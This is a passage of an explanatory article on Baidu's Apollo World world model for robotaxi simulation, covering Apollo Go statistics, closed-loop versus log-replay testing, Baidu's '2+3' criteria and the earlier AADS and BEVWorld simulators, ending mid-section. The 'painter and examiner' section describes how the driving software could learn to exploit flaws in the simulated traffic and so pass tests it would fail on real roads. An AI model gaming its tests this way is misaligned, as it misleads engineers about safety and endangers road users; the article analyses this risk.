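# Apollo World: Baidu's world model for autonomous driving

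## What was reported in October 2026 and what a driving world model is

Apollo World is a simulator for self-driving cars that the Chinese technology company Baidu first showed in November 2026. It is a world model, a type of AI system that learns to predict how an environment will change, given its present state and an action taken in it. Baidu uses Apollo World to train and test the software of Apollo Go (in Chinese, Luobo Kuaipao), its driverless taxi service.

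The project became public on 28 October 2026, when the Chinese financial paper STAR Market Daily reported that Baidu was developing a world model and would soon share its progress. TechNode's *Baidu reportedly developing world model as autonomous-driving ambitions expand* (2026), a short English account of that report, mentions autonomous driving as a possible application, where better prediction of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and road conditions could improve a car's planning. 南方财经's *百度将披露世界模型研发进展，或先用于自动驾驶* (2026) reproduces the original Chinese text, which is just as tentative. It also mentions Baidu's work for more than 50 robotics companies, including the humanoid-robot maker Unitree, so driving was only the most likely guess. STAR Market Daily could not establish what the model was for or how it related to Apollo Go, and Baidu did not comment.

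Baidu settled both points six days later, on 3 November, when it presented Apollo World at an event in Shenzhen as a virtual city for robotaxis. According to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026), Baidu already uses the system to train the fleet that Apollo Go is to operate globally. 可 (2026), in *百度首次披露Apollo World具身世界模型*, mentions testing and validation instead of training, and Baidu appears to mean both. Baidu now mentioned robots only to say that the same technology could later serve them.

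### Apollo Go in late 2026

Reuters calls Apollo Go the largest robotaxi operator in China. At the Shenzhen event, Baidu said the service covered 28 cities and had provided more than 23 million trips, according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4 Autonomous* (2026). Its cars had driven over 350 million kilometres autonomously, including over 240 million with nobody at the wheel.

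The 350 million kilometres Baidu showed on stage in Shenzhen was already out of date. Baidu published its third-quarter results on 16 November, and Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) cites them as showing that the service covered 30 cities as of October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the quarter, for a total of more than 390 million. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, dates that total to 31 October, three days before the Shenzhen event. At 34 million kilometres a quarter, the cars need about three and a half months to get from 350 million to 390 million, so the figure shown on stage was probably from the summer.

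For comparison, Baidu (2025) reported 22 cities in October 2025, and China Daily gave the number of rides at that time.

| Count | Cities | Rides | Autonomous km | Fully driverless km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 22 | over 17 million | 240 million | 140 million |
| Shenzhen event, 3 November 2026 | 28 | over 23 million | over 350 million | over 240 million |
| Third-quarter results, 16 November 2026 | 30 | no new total | over 390 million | no new total |

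Between the October 2025 count and the one from Shenzhen, the cars added roughly 110 million kilometres, about 100 million of them driverless. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) notes that Apollo Go now runs entirely without drivers on the Chinese mainland. It also offers paid driverless rides in Dubai, but it is still testing in London with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, and in Hong Kong it runs driverless tests on the airport island. Traffic keeps to the left in London and Hong Kong and to the right on the mainland, and software that works on one side of the road has to be shown to work on the other.

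### Level 4 and the sensors of a robotaxi

Apollo Go operates at Level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation maintained by the engineering association SAE International. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a defined area and set of conditions. For example, an operator may serve only some districts of a city or suspend the service in heavy rain. Within those limits, the software has to bring the car to a safe state when something fails, because nobody is on hand to take the wheel. At Level 2, the level of most driver assistance in private cars, a person must watch the road throughout and correct the system's errors. Companies developing Level 4 cars usually begin with a safety driver on board who can take over from the software.

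The software works from sensor data, chiefly camera images and lidar. A camera records colour and texture, which the car needs to read traffic lights, lane markings and signs, but a single image captures distance only indirectly. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. If a pulse comes back after 200 nanoseconds, it has travelled about 60 metres, so the surface that reflected it is about 30 metres away. Many thousands of these measurements form a three-dimensional cloud of points with accurate geometry but no colour. A simulator for a car that relies on both kinds of data has to generate both, and they have to agree. If the camera image shows a van, the lidar data must include a van-shaped cluster of points at the right distance.

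### From separate modules to one network

For most of the past decade, developers divided the driving task among separate modules. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction estimates where those objects will go, and planning chooses a path for the car. Each module uses the output of the one before it, including any mistakes. If perception places a cyclist half a metre too far to the left, prediction may wrongly forecast that the cyclist will cross the car's lane, and planning will then brake unnecessarily.

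Wang Liang, chief architect of Baidu's Intelligent Driving Group, blames this layered design for what he calls an "impossible triangle". In Gasgoo's account of his speech, robotaxi companies struggle to achieve absolute safety, a ride that feels like human driving, and coverage of every kind of road in many cities all at once, because errors compound from module to module and engineers have to patch the gaps with hand-written rules. A rule that suits the junctions of Wuhan may make the car drive too cautiously or clumsily elsewhere.

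An end-to-end driving model replaces the modules with one neural network that turns sensor data into driving actions. Training can then adjust the whole chain at once, but engineers lose the intermediate results they used to check. With modules, they can see whether perception missed a cyclist or planning failed to account for one that perception had detected. A single network does not provide these results by default, and retraining it to fix one manoeuvre can unintentionally change others. According to Lucia, Wang described end-to-end models as less predictable and gave this as a reason for testing them virtually before Baidu deploys them at scale.

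Apollo Go has moved to end-to-end software but has not yet driven far with it. 金融界's *百度Apollo首次披露Apollo World世界模型，已在萝卜快跑测试中投入使用* (2026) reports more than one million fully driverless kilometres on this software. If the true number is close to one million, that is about 0.4% of the 240 million driverless kilometres in Apollo Go's record. The other 99% or so would have been driven on older software, and would be of limited help in judging the new kind. AI Driver, Baidu's name for the driving software that Apollo World trains and tests, has therefore driven much less than the headline totals suggest.

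### What a world model computes

Companies use the term "world model" loosely. Gasgoo lists video generators, three-dimensional environments that users can explore, and models that predict how surroundings change in response to actions, all sold under that name. Li (2025), in *World models new driver for auto autonomy*, defines world models broadly as neural networks that represent and simulate the dynamics of the real world, including physical properties and spatial relationships.

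For driving, a narrower definition is more useful. A world model is a probability distribution over the next state of the scene, given the states so far and an action:

p(s[t+1] | s[1..t], a[t])

The state s[t] describes the scene at time step t. It can be a list of positions and speeds, or the camera images and lidar points themselves. The term s[1..t] covers the whole history up to now, because a single instant does not show whether a cyclist has been drifting towards the lane. The action a[t] is what the car does at that step, such as steering or braking. The result is a distribution rather than a single answer because traffic is uncertain.

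Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 30 metres ahead (the probabilities here are invented). If the car keeps its speed, the model might predict a 10% chance that the pedestrian will be on the road two seconds later. If the car brakes, the chance might rise to 60%, because people often start to cross when a driver slows down for them. The history is the same in both cases, so the forecasts differ only because of the car's action.

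Baidu's two minimum requirements for a world model, causality and interactivity, correspond closely to the parts of this formula (罗, 2026, *让AI教AI开车？*). Causality means that the model predicts the next moment from the current state, with time running in one direction only, so nothing later than t appears to the right of the bar. Interactivity means that an action fed into the model, a[t] in the formula, changes the future it produces. Many video generators meet neither requirement. They compute all the frames of a clip together, so later frames influence earlier ones, and they can't take a steering command halfway through. Their clips can look real and still be useless for testing a driver.

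To get more than one step ahead, the model runs repeatedly. It draws one possible next state from the distribution, adds it to the history, takes in the next action and draws again. This is autoregressive generation, and one continuous run of it from a starting state is a rollout. The probability of a whole rollout, for a given series of actions, is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

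p(s[t+1..T] | s[1..t], a[t..T-1]) = product, for k from t to T-1, of p(s[k+1] | s[1..k], a[k])

The product also shows a weakness of long simulations. After the first step, the model works from states it generated itself, so a small error becomes part of the history for every later step. At ten steps a second, a 20-minute taxi ride takes 12,000 steps. If a parked van shifted one centimetre in the same direction at each step, it would end up 120 metres from where it started.

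### Planning in the car and testing outside it

A world model can do two different jobs in autonomous driving. One is to help the car plan while it drives. The software proposes several actions, predicts what would happen over the next few seconds after each one, scores the outcomes for safety and comfort, and carries out the action with the best expected score. 罗 reports that the bank Morgan Stanley calls world models an "imagination engine" because they let an AI system try out an action virtually before taking it.

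The Chinese carmaker Nio has had a world model in the cars it sells since May 2025. According to Li, the model can simulate 216 possible scenarios within 100 milliseconds, and an algorithm then picks the best path. The time limit is strict because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.4 metres in that time.

The other job is simulation. The world model runs on a company's servers and simulates the road that the driving software under test drives on. A rollout may have to last for a whole trip, and it has to supply the sensor data that the software would receive in a real car. Huawei's driving system, Qiankun ADS 4.0, has separate components for the two jobs. One runs in the cloud and generates scenarios and training data, and the other runs in the vehicle and interprets the scene in real time.

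Li also cites a white paper by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which found that more than 80% of autonomous-driving algorithms use world models as a training aid. The practice was therefore already common a year before Baidu's announcement. However, the figure covers any auxiliary use, including producing short synthetic videos, and does not show how many companies let a car drive complete trips inside such a model.

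The October report suggested that the model would be used for planning in the car, since it described better prediction and decisions in complex traffic. A week later, Baidu presented Apollo World as a simulator. Errors have different consequences in these two uses. A forecasting error in the car leads to one bad manoeuvre, which the next forecast may still correct. An error in the simulator can allow a flawed version of the software to pass testing, and the company may then install it across its fleet.

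### Log replay and closed-loop simulation

Simulation in autonomous driving is much older than world models. For over a decade, engineers have tested new versions of their software by replaying recordings of real drives. In this method, called log replay, other road users follow their recorded paths regardless of what the tested car does.

Wang explained the fault in log replay at the Shenzhen event, and Gasgoo illustrates it with a lane change. Suppose a new version of the software changes lane one second earlier than the version that made the recording. On a real road, nearby drivers would respond, perhaps by slowing down or closing the gap, but in the replay they drive exactly as they did before. A car coming up in the neighbouring lane may run straight through the tested car, and the simulator registers a crash that a real driver would probably have prevented by braking. The replay can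 also pass a risky manoeuvre, because a driver who would have sped up to block the gap leaves it open in the recording. The test is invalid once the tested car leaves the recorded path.

The recorded sensor data becomes wrong at the same moment, because the cameras filmed the street from the original car's position. Replay remains valid for testing anything that does not depend on the car's choices, such as whether a new perception module finds the pedestrians in old footage. It is therefore least useful for updates that change how the car drives, as most updates to an end-to-end model do.

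Closed-loop simulation removes this fault by making the scene depend on the tested car. The simulator sends sensor data to the driving software, which returns an action. The simulator then moves the car accordingly, computes what every other road user does next, and generates new sensor data from the car's new position. The cycle repeats until the trip ends. In the notation above, log replay fixes the other road users' part of s[t+1] in advance, whereas a closed-loop simulator draws it from a distribution that depends on a[t].

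A world model is one way of building such a loop, and Apollo World uses it with simulated road users that make their own decisions. Unlike the recorded drivers in a log replay, who behave as real people did on one day in one street, these simulated drivers can respond to new events. But a model generates their responses, so the test result depends on how good that model is. In the lane-change example, the result depends on how the car approaching from behind reacts. If its simulated driver always brakes to let others in, the software will pass however sharply it cuts in. If the simulated driver never gives way, the same manoeuvre ends in a collision, and the engineers may make the software more timid than real traffic requires. To trust either result, Baidu would have to know how often drivers in Shenzhen, Dubai or London give way, and how often their simulated counterparts do.

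## Apollo World: the system Baidu showed in November 2026

Baidu describes Apollo World as an "agent-driven, full-modality world model" (translation from Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test*, 2026). "Agent-driven" refers to the simulated road users, and "full-modality" means that the model generates both camera images and lidar points. Wang Liang and Yang Ze, who leads the world-model team, presented the system in Shenzhen. Nearly all public information about it comes from press accounts of their talks and demonstration videos, so it reflects what Baidu chose to show.

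### One cycle of the loop

罗 gives the fullest account of the simulation, which runs in a closed loop as described above. In each cycle, Apollo World generates camera images and a lidar point cloud, and the AI Driver outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. Apollo World uses these commands and the current scene to compute the next traffic state, including how the simulated road users react, and then generates new sensor data.

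Because Apollo World supplies sensor data, the AI Driver can run in it much as it runs in a car. Many older simulators instead give the planning module a list of objects with their positions and speeds, which takes far less computing. An end-to-end driving model has no separate planning module to accept such a list, so Baidu needs a simulator that produces images and point clouds to test one in a closed loop.

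Each cycle covers a fraction of a second. Wang said a driverless car has to make safety decisions within 1/30 of a second, according to 东方财富网's *百度首次披露Apollo World世界模型 提出“2+3”世界模型判定标尺* (2026). A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 46 centimetres in that time. Baidu has not disclosed how many cycles Apollo World runs per second, but at 30 cycles a second, one minute of driving would take 1,800 cycles.

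### Taking the ramp or staying on the surface road

One of Baidu's demonstrations is set where a ramp leads up to an elevated road, a common layout in large Chinese cities. If the tested car takes the ramp, a car beside it can merge, but if the tested car stays on the surface road, the other car may stop and wait.

If the tested car is driving at 36 kilometres an hour, 40 metres before the split, and the simulation runs at ten cycles a second, the car reaches the split after 40 cycles. For about the first 20, the AI Driver's commands and the traffic can be the same in both cases. Then, in the case where the car takes the ramp, the steering command changes by a few degrees. Over the next second the car moves sideways out of its place in the lane, and the neighbour becomes more likely to move in. In the other case, the car keeps its place and the neighbour slows down.

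The two versions keep diverging after that. If a neighbouring car stops, the car behind it may brake or pull out, so the AI Driver meets different traffic further on. With a log replay, engineers could properly test only the choice that the recorded car had made.

Apollo World takes control signals such as steering, throttle and brake as input. If it receives nothing about the route, nearby simulated road users have to respond to the car's movement, as human drivers would. Human drivers also look at the indicator, which would clearly matter at a ramp, but Baidu has not said whether the AI Driver's indicator signal reaches the simulated road users.

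罗 attributes the different outcomes to joint modelling, which predicts the next moves of the tested car and the road users around it together. If two cars on either side of a gap each had a 50% chance of moving into it, a model that drew their moves separately would have both move in and collide 25% of the time. Real drivers watch each other, so they collide much less often. Very short time steps reduce the problem, because one car can back off as soon as the other starts to move.

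How Baidu builds the simulated road users is less clear. The company describes each one as an agent with its own perception, goals and behaviour, but it also describes a model that computes the traffic state as a whole. The agents could be separate programs that share a street or parts of one network's prediction. Engineers can easily make one driver more aggressive without changing the others if each is a separate program, whereas a single network would need an additional input for each driver's style.

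The demonstration shows that the neighbour's behaviour depends on what the tested car does, but not whether the neighbour waits as often as real drivers do. Baidu could check this by collecting recordings of similar ramps, running each situation many times in Apollo World, and comparing how often the neighbour waits. It has not published such a comparison.

### How the model generates the next moment

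Baidu calls the underlying technology a causal autoregressive multimodal generative model. This is the step-by-step generation described earlier, applied to two kinds of sensor data at once. With c for the camera images, l for the lidar points and a for the car's action, every step draws from the distribution

p(c[t+1], l[t+1] | c[1..t], l[1..t], a[t])

Working forwards in this way makes it harder to keep objects consistent. A video generator that computes a whole clip together can adjust the beginning to fit the end. Apollo World cannot do this, because later frames depend on commands that the AI Driver has not yet given. Once it has sent out a frame, it has to continue from that frame, even if the frame contains mistakes.

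*A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists how a model handles time and represents space as core design choices, which influence how far ahead it can predict and how physically faithful it is. Baidu has explained how Apollo World handles time, but not whether it represents space as flat images, a map viewed from above, a three-dimensional grid or something else. This choice affects whether a parked van keeps its size and place in the model's predictions as the car drives around it.

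The camera and the lidar also have to show the same future. In the formula above, a single draw produces both c and l. If Baidu used two independent generators instead, each could be accurate by itself, but their combined output could still be wrong. For example, if a pedestrian had a 30% chance of stepping into the road in the next second, their outputs would conflict about whether the pedestrian did so in 42% of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

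This would badly affect the AI Driver because its model, Wang told Lucia, fuses camera and lidar data. Yang said the combination provides more information than vision alone. Contradictory data could make the software brake for a person who shows up in only one sensor's output, and engineers would record a fault that the simulator caused. The damage could be worse in training, because the software might learn to ignore lidar.

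Some disagreement between sensors is realistic, however. A lidar may need a tenth of a second per scan, during which a car crossing at 54 kilometres an hour moves 1.5 metres, while a camera captures the car almost instantly. Real sensors also lose points on wet or reflective surfaces. An accurate simulator would reproduce these errors, and software trained only on perfectly matched data could be unprepared for them. Baidu has said the sensors in Apollo World share one future, but has given no details about simulated sensor errors.

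### Traffic, weather and scenery

Engineers can make the traffic in Apollo World denser, and they can make other drivers more aggressive or more cautious and law-abiding. The same route from the same starting point can therefore be easy in one run and difficult in the next, which helps engineers find faults. If the AI Driver handles a merge in light traffic but fails in heavy traffic, they can increase the traffic gradually to find the density at which it starts to fail.

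Engineers then need to correct the results to estimate risk on real roads. For example, a dangerous cut-in might happen once every 1,000 kilometres in a real city, and engineers might raise this to once every 10 kilometres in the simulation. If the AI Driver crashes in one cut-in out of 100, it would crash once every 1,000 simulated kilometres but only once every 100,000 real ones. The correction works only if Baidu knows how often cut-ins happen in that city and if the simulated ones are about as difficult as the real ones.

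Apollo World can also change the scenery and weather. 罗 describes switching a stretch of road to a rainforest, a desert, a coast, a tunnel, a snowy forest or a road under the northern lights, while the road stays largely the same. Apollo Go needs to drive in few of these places, but they allow a clean comparison of how the AI Driver handles different surroundings. If it keeps its lane in the desert and drifts out of it in the forest, the cause must be something in the light or surroundings.

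When Apollo World changes the scenery, it may need to change more than the images. Snow makes a road slippery, and it can hide lane markings and lead people to walk in the road. If Apollo World changed only the appearance, a test in snow would check the AI Driver's perception, but engineers would learn little about its ability to stop. 罗 mentions that the sensor signals change with the scenery, but Baidu has not published measurements of whether the tyres' grip changes too.

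### Whole trips and virtual fleets

Apollo World can simulate a complete taxi trip. 南方财经 lists the stages: the car accepts an order, drives to the pick-up point, picks up the passenger, drives to the destination and drops them off. Yang said the car can travel between any two points in the virtual city, according to 可. He also told the press that "Apollo World focuses more on closed-loop simulation of complete tasks", Lucia reports.

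A trip contains problems that short scenes leave out. At the pick-up, the car has to stop without blocking a bus lane or opening a door into a cyclist's path. Some decisions have consequences much later. A car may pass a stopped lorry safely by moving into the right-hand lane, but at the next junction that lane may be for right turns only. A test that ended after the lorry would count the manoeuvre as a success.

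Baidu showed routes in several cities and regions, including coastal roads, tree-lined avenues and roads near airports and schools. It has not made clear whether these are copies of real streets or new places of a similar kind. The difference hardly matters for general training, but before Apollo Go opens in a new district of London, engineers would want to test the actual junctions there, including their lane markings and sightlines.

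Several virtual cars can make different trips at the same time, which Baidu calls a virtual fleet. Baidu says the system can cover up to 100,000 kilometres a day, which would take about 170 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 kilometres an hour. Each car may run in its own copy of the city, which is the simplest arrangement, or they may share one. Only a shared city would let engineers test what happens when two robotaxis meet in a narrow street and each waits for the other.

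### What Apollo World learned from

Baidu trained Apollo World on more than one billion high-value frames, according to Lucia. Baidu has not defined a frame, so the number is hard to interpret. At ten recordings a second, a billion frames amount to about 28,000 hours of driving if a frame is all the sensor data from one moment, or about 2,800 hours if it is one image from one of ten cameras. The 350 million kilometres that Baidu reported for Apollo Go in Shenzhen would have taken 14 million hours at an average of 25 kilometres an hour. The training data would equal at most about 0.2% of that driving.

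Selecting a small part of the recordings makes sense because most show a car following another car or waiting at a light, and another million hours of this would teach the model little. But the selection also changes what the model learns about how often things happen. If engineers choose mainly recordings of sudden braking and jaywalking, the model will generate traffic in which both happen too often. Baidu could correct for this in training or with the traffic controls, but it has not said whether it does.

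Gasgoo's *Let AI Train AI, Baidu First Reveals Apollo World Model* (2026) describes a loop between the virtual city and the real fleet. Baidu takes difficult situations from Apollo Go's trips, turns them into tests that engineers can repeat and vary, and uses the results to improve the cars' software. The improved cars then record new situations. Apollo World can also generate situations the fleet has never encountered.

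These new situations are the hardest to check. Baidu can compare simulated ordinary traffic with what really happened, but for a situation that has never occurred, it has to trust that the model generalises correctly. The fleet's recordings show how people behave around Apollo Go's present software. If a new version drives more assertively, the recordings contain few examples of how other road users react to such driving. Collisions are also rare in the recordings, so there is little data on what a car does after being hit.

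The AI Driver also learns inside Apollo World. According to 罗, it adjusts its strategy in response to feedback from the virtual environment. This sounds like reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a high score. Baidu has not confirmed the method or published the scoring rules, which would strongly affect how the AI Driver behaves. For example, rewarding short journey times would produce a different driving style from penalising every hard brake.

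### Baidu's "2+3" criteria

At the event Baidu proposed a set of criteria called "2+3" for judging any world model. A model must first meet the two requirements already described, causality and interactivity. Physical accuracy, persistence and real-time speed then determine how good it is. Baidu did not publish a score for Apollo World on any of the five.

Baidu's criteria suit its own product. 罗 compares Apollo World with Sora, OpenAI's discontinued video generator, and Marble, a World Labs model that creates three-dimensional spaces for users to explore. A finished video fails Baidu's criteria, and a space that only lets a visitor walk around would probably fail too, though both can still serve their own purposes well. The threshold is sensible for testing a driver, but it is difficult to measure how far a system exceeds it.

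**Causality.** To check that later events never influence earlier ones, engineers could run the model twice from the same state with the same random numbers, giving identical commands for the first five seconds and different ones afterwards. The first five seconds of the two runs must match exactly. A model that generates frame by frame should pass easily.

Passing would not prove that the model has learned cause and effect. Drivers often brake because they notice something the sensors barely captured, such as a child's feet under a parked van. In the recordings, pedestrians therefore tend to appear shortly after a car brakes, and a model may learn to predict pedestrians from braking. In simulation, it would then produce extra pedestrians whenever the AI Driver braked, and the AI Driver might learn to brake less.

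Statisticians distinguish p(s | a), the probability of an outcome s when a driver happened to take action a, from p(s | do(a)), the probability of s when someone sets the action regardless of the circumstances. A simulator needs the second probability. Baidu could estimate it by making small, harmless changes to a real car's speed at random, then check whether Apollo World predicts how other people respond.

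The ramp demonstration shows interactivity, meaning that an action changes what happens next, but a proper test would repeat it in many kinds of situations. Engineers should also check that road users don't react when they shouldn't. For example, a driver two streets away, behind a row of buildings, should not slow down because the tested car braked. A model that predicts all traffic together could easily learn false connections like this.

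**Physical accuracy.** Baidu includes two different things here: whether the simulated states obey the laws of the physical world, and whether abilities learned in simulation still work on real roads. 罗 gives longer braking distances in rain as an example. The minimum stopping distance of a braking car is approximately

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. From 50 kilometres an hour, a car needs about 14 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and about 25 metres on a wet one with μ = 0.4. Baidu could let the AI Driver brake on simulated wet roads and compare the distances with measurements from a test track. Simulators traditionally calculate a car's motion from equations like this one. A world model may instead learn it from recordings, in which case rarely recorded manoeuvres, such as emergency braking in heavy rain,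 are likely to be the least accurate.

To check whether abilities transfer to real roads, engineers would also have to run several versions of the AI Driver both in Apollo World and on the road, and see whether the versions that do better in one also do better in the other.

**Persistence.** A persistent world stays stable over a long run. 南方财经 explains that objects do not vanish and details do not drift. 罗 adds that what simulated road users did earlier has to carry over into what happens later. This is much harder over a whole trip than in a short demonstration. At an assumed ten frames a second, a 30-minute trip has 18,000 frames. If each frame independently has the same small probability q of a serious fault, the chance of a fault-free trip is (1 − q)^18,000. For this to reach 90%, q must be below about 0.0000059, or six faults per million frames.

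| Faults per frame | Ten-second clips without a fault | 30-minute trips without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 98% |

A model with one fault in 10,000 frames would therefore look nearly perfect in short videos but still make at least one fault in five out of six trips. At 30 frames a second, the requirement would be three times as strict.

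Real faults are unlikely to be independent. Each frame builds on the previous ones, so errors may become more frequent as the trip goes on. Faults may also concentrate in a few difficult places, such as crowded junctions, in which case more trips would have no faults for the same average rate. A tree that changes shape also matters less than a cyclist who disappears behind a bus and never reappears.

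One practical test is to drive the tested car around the block and check whether the parked cars are still where they were. Baidu could also run 29 randomly chosen half-hour trips, which is less than 15 hours of simulated driving. If none had a serious fault, Baidu could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such trips are free of serious faults.

**Real-time speed.** Reuters reports that Apollo World can produce camera and lidar data in real time. *Baidu Unveils Apollo World* (Sia, 2026) adds that Baidu's criterion also requires computing time to remain stable as the generated world becomes more complex. Measuring the time per frame on an empty road and at a junction with 200 people and vehicles would test this, but Baidu has not published either measurement.

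A slow simulator can still give valid results, because engineers can pause the simulated clock while the simulator computes the next frame. But they can test fewer kilometres per day, and each kilometre costs more. Speed affects validity when the test includes the AI Driver's delay. If its computer takes 50 milliseconds to respond, the simulated traffic has to keep moving for those 50 milliseconds, or the software will appear to react faster than it does on the road.

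### The painter and the examiner

Wang summed up the purpose of these criteria by saying that a world model should be an "examiner" of driving safety and not a "painter" of videos. He argued that a driverless car has almost no room for error because it weighs almost two tonnes and shares the road with people whose behaviour it cannot predict. The examples Gasgoo reports include a child running across the street and an arguing couple who suddenly lie down in the car's blind spot. Baidu cannot stage such events with real people, and an attractive video of them would not show whether the car stops in time.

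Image quality still matters for an end-to-end driving model that takes camera images as input. A slightly blurred traffic light can change what the AI Driver does, even if a human viewer hardly notices the blur. The generated images need to affect the AI Driver in the same way as real ones, whether or not they look beautiful. Baidu could test this by recreating recorded scenes in Apollo World and comparing the AI Driver's commands for the real and generated data.

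Baidu also uses Apollo World to train the AI Driver, not only to test it. 罗 calls Apollo World both a coach and an examiner, and 东方财富网 calls the AI Driver its "student". The AI Driver may therefore learn to exploit errors in the simulation. If the simulated drivers brake a little too readily, it can learn in training to force its way into a lane. It will then pass a test with the same simulated drivers, and more virtual kilometres will not reveal the mistake. Keeping some scenarios out of training would not be enough, because the same model would still control the traffic in them. Baidu would need road users from a separately trained model, or evidence from real roads. Road testing, which each version of the AI Driver still goes through, provides such evidence.

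### Extension to robots

Baidu has not named a product or a date for using the technology in robots. Wang considers driving the harder problem because, in his view, a robot that dances or folds clothes carries out planned movements in a limited space, while a car has to deal continuously with other road users in the open. 东方财富网 also reports a contrary view from the industry, that a self-driving car is more like a box avoiding obstacles in two dimensions and is very different from a household robot working in three dimensions.

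Both comparisons suggest that only part of Apollo World would carry over to robots. A robot could use the same kind of loop, in which a model generates sensor data, receives an action and computes what follows. But a household robot has to grip, push and fold things, while a self-driving car has to avoid touching anything. Traffic data contains almost no examples of how a shirt moves when someone lifts it by the sleeve, so Baidu would have to collect new data.

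### What Baidu has not disclosed

Baidu does not appear to have published a technical report or a product page for Apollo World. Among the missing information is:

- the size of the model and the computing power it needs, which determine what a simulated kilometre costs;
- the frame rate and the resolution of the images and point clouds;
- the longest rollout that the model has completed without a serious fault;
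- error figures for the sensor data, the movement of the tested car and the behaviour of simulated road users;
- the cities and driving conditions in the training data;
- the rules that decide whether the AI Driver passes a test.

The error figures are the most important of these, because a model of any size or frame rate is a good test only if its results match those from the road. Baidu published its third-quarter results on 16 November. According to 杨's summary, they include new figures for Apollo Go and several of Baidu's other AI products, but nothing about Apollo World.

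## AADS and BEVWorld, Baidu's earlier published simulators

Later in November 2026, Baidu answered several questions that its Shenzhen presentation had left open. The technical report *Apollo World* (Baidu's World Model Team, 2026) describes the system's design and gives error figures for its traffic and sensor data.

Baidu researchers had already described two driving simulators in full, AADS (2019) and BEVWorld (2024). Log replay fails because a simulator has to show the street from positions where no car recorded it, and the two simulators solve this problem differently. AADS adds simulated vehicles to scans of real streets, while BEVWorld generates the whole scene with a neural network. The Apollo World report cites neither paper and shares no authors with them, so nothing indicates that Baidu reused parts of either simulator.

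### AADS: scanned streets with simulated traffic

Most driving simulators in 2019 used three-dimensional street models built by artists, as video games do. The models were expensive to build, and software trained on the artificial-looking images did worse on real ones. *AADS* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2019), short for "augmented autonomous driving simulation", instead used photographs of real streets as the background.

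The researchers drove a car with laser scanners and a stereo camera through the streets at about 30 kilometres an hour, taking roughly one picture per metre. They then removed the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians from the pictures and the laser data and filled in the holes, leaving an empty street.

To show this street from a new position, AADS takes the four nearest photographs and uses the laser data to work out how far away each pixel is. When a camera moves sideways by a distance b, an object at distance Z shifts in the image by approximately

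shift = f × b / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a one-metre move shifts a lamp post ten metres away by 100 pixels and a building 100 metres away by only ten. AADS shifts all four photographs in this way, then takes the colour of each pixel from one of them, choosing so that the seams show as little as possible. The tested car can therefore change lanes, but the image gets worse the further it moves from where the camera was.

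The simulated traffic is based on about 1,000 kilometres of trajectories that Baidu had collected from cars, cyclists and pedestrians in Beijing. At each frame, the simulator gives every road user the recorded velocity with the lowest total penalty for sudden changes of speed, likely collisions and movement in the wrong direction. On a straight four-lane road, the resulting speeds and smallest distances between road users matched the recorded ones more closely than an earlier method's did. However, a straight road is an easy case, so the comparison provides little evidence about how often drivers give way at a ramp or a junction.

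AADS then draws three-dimensional models of the vehicles into the photographs, with shadows that match the original lighting. For the lidar data, it calculates where each laser beam would hit the scanned street or an inserted vehicle. Li and colleagues first measured real lidar units and found that beams usually pointed one to three degrees away from their nominal vertical angle. At 30 metres, an error of one degree moves a point by about half a metre.

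### What the AADS experiments measured

The researchers mainly tested AADS as a source of training data. In the largest experiment, they trained a network to find and outline road users in lidar data, using different mixtures of simulated frames and hand-labelled real frames. They scored the network by mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when the network finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

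| Training data | Score on real data |
|---|---|
| 100,000 simulated frames | 83.0 |
| 16,000 real frames | 86.3 |
| 100,000 simulated, then 1,600 real | 86.4 |
| 100,000 real frames | 88.5 |
| 100,000 simulated, then 32,000 real | 88.9 |
| 100,000 simulated, then 100,000 real | 89.3 |

A model trained only on simulated data did worse than one trained on 16,000 real frames. But a model trained on simulated data and then on 1,600 real frames matched the one trained on 16,000, using 90% fewer real frames. Matching the higher accuracy reached with 100,000 real frames took 32,000 after training on simulated data, or 68% fewer.

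Realistic traffic contributed to this result. When the researchers placed the vehicles at random or by simple rules, the networks scored 4 to 7% lower. Placing cars where they normally are apparently helps even a network that only has to recognise them.

The evidence for the camera images is weaker. Adding 800 AADS images to 1,600 real ones improved vehicle detection in another dataset by about 1%. The researchers did not test adding 800 real images or 800 images from a game-like simulator instead, so some of the gain may come from having more training data.

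These experiments show that AADS's simulated data resembles real data closely enough to train perception, which is a lower requirement than predicting how often a robotaxi would crash. Driving software did not steer a car through AADS in any of them. AADS also could not change the weather or light from the day of the scan.

### BEVWorld: compressing the scene into one map

*BEVWorld* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) takes a few moments of camera and lidar data, together with the car's planned actions, and generates what the sensors would record over the next three seconds. It does not need a scan of the street. The model compresses the scene, predicts its future, and turns the prediction back into sensor data.

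The compressed form is a latent representation, a set of numbers that a network has learned to use as a summary of its input. A second network can reconstruct the input from these numbers, though they have no fixed meaning such as "red" or "12 metres". BEVWorld arranges them in a grid that covers the ground around the car as seen from above, called a bird's-eye view (BEV). In a camera image, a van can hide the car behind it, and a small object nearby can look as large as a big one far away. *HERMES++* (2026), a paper on a later driving world model, explains that a view from above preserves the real distances between things.

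To fill the grid, BEVWorld first sorts the lidar points into vertical columns above the cells. It then picks four points at different heights in each column, works out where they would appear in the camera images, and collects the image features there. A network combines these with the lidar features and compresses the result to four numbers per cell.

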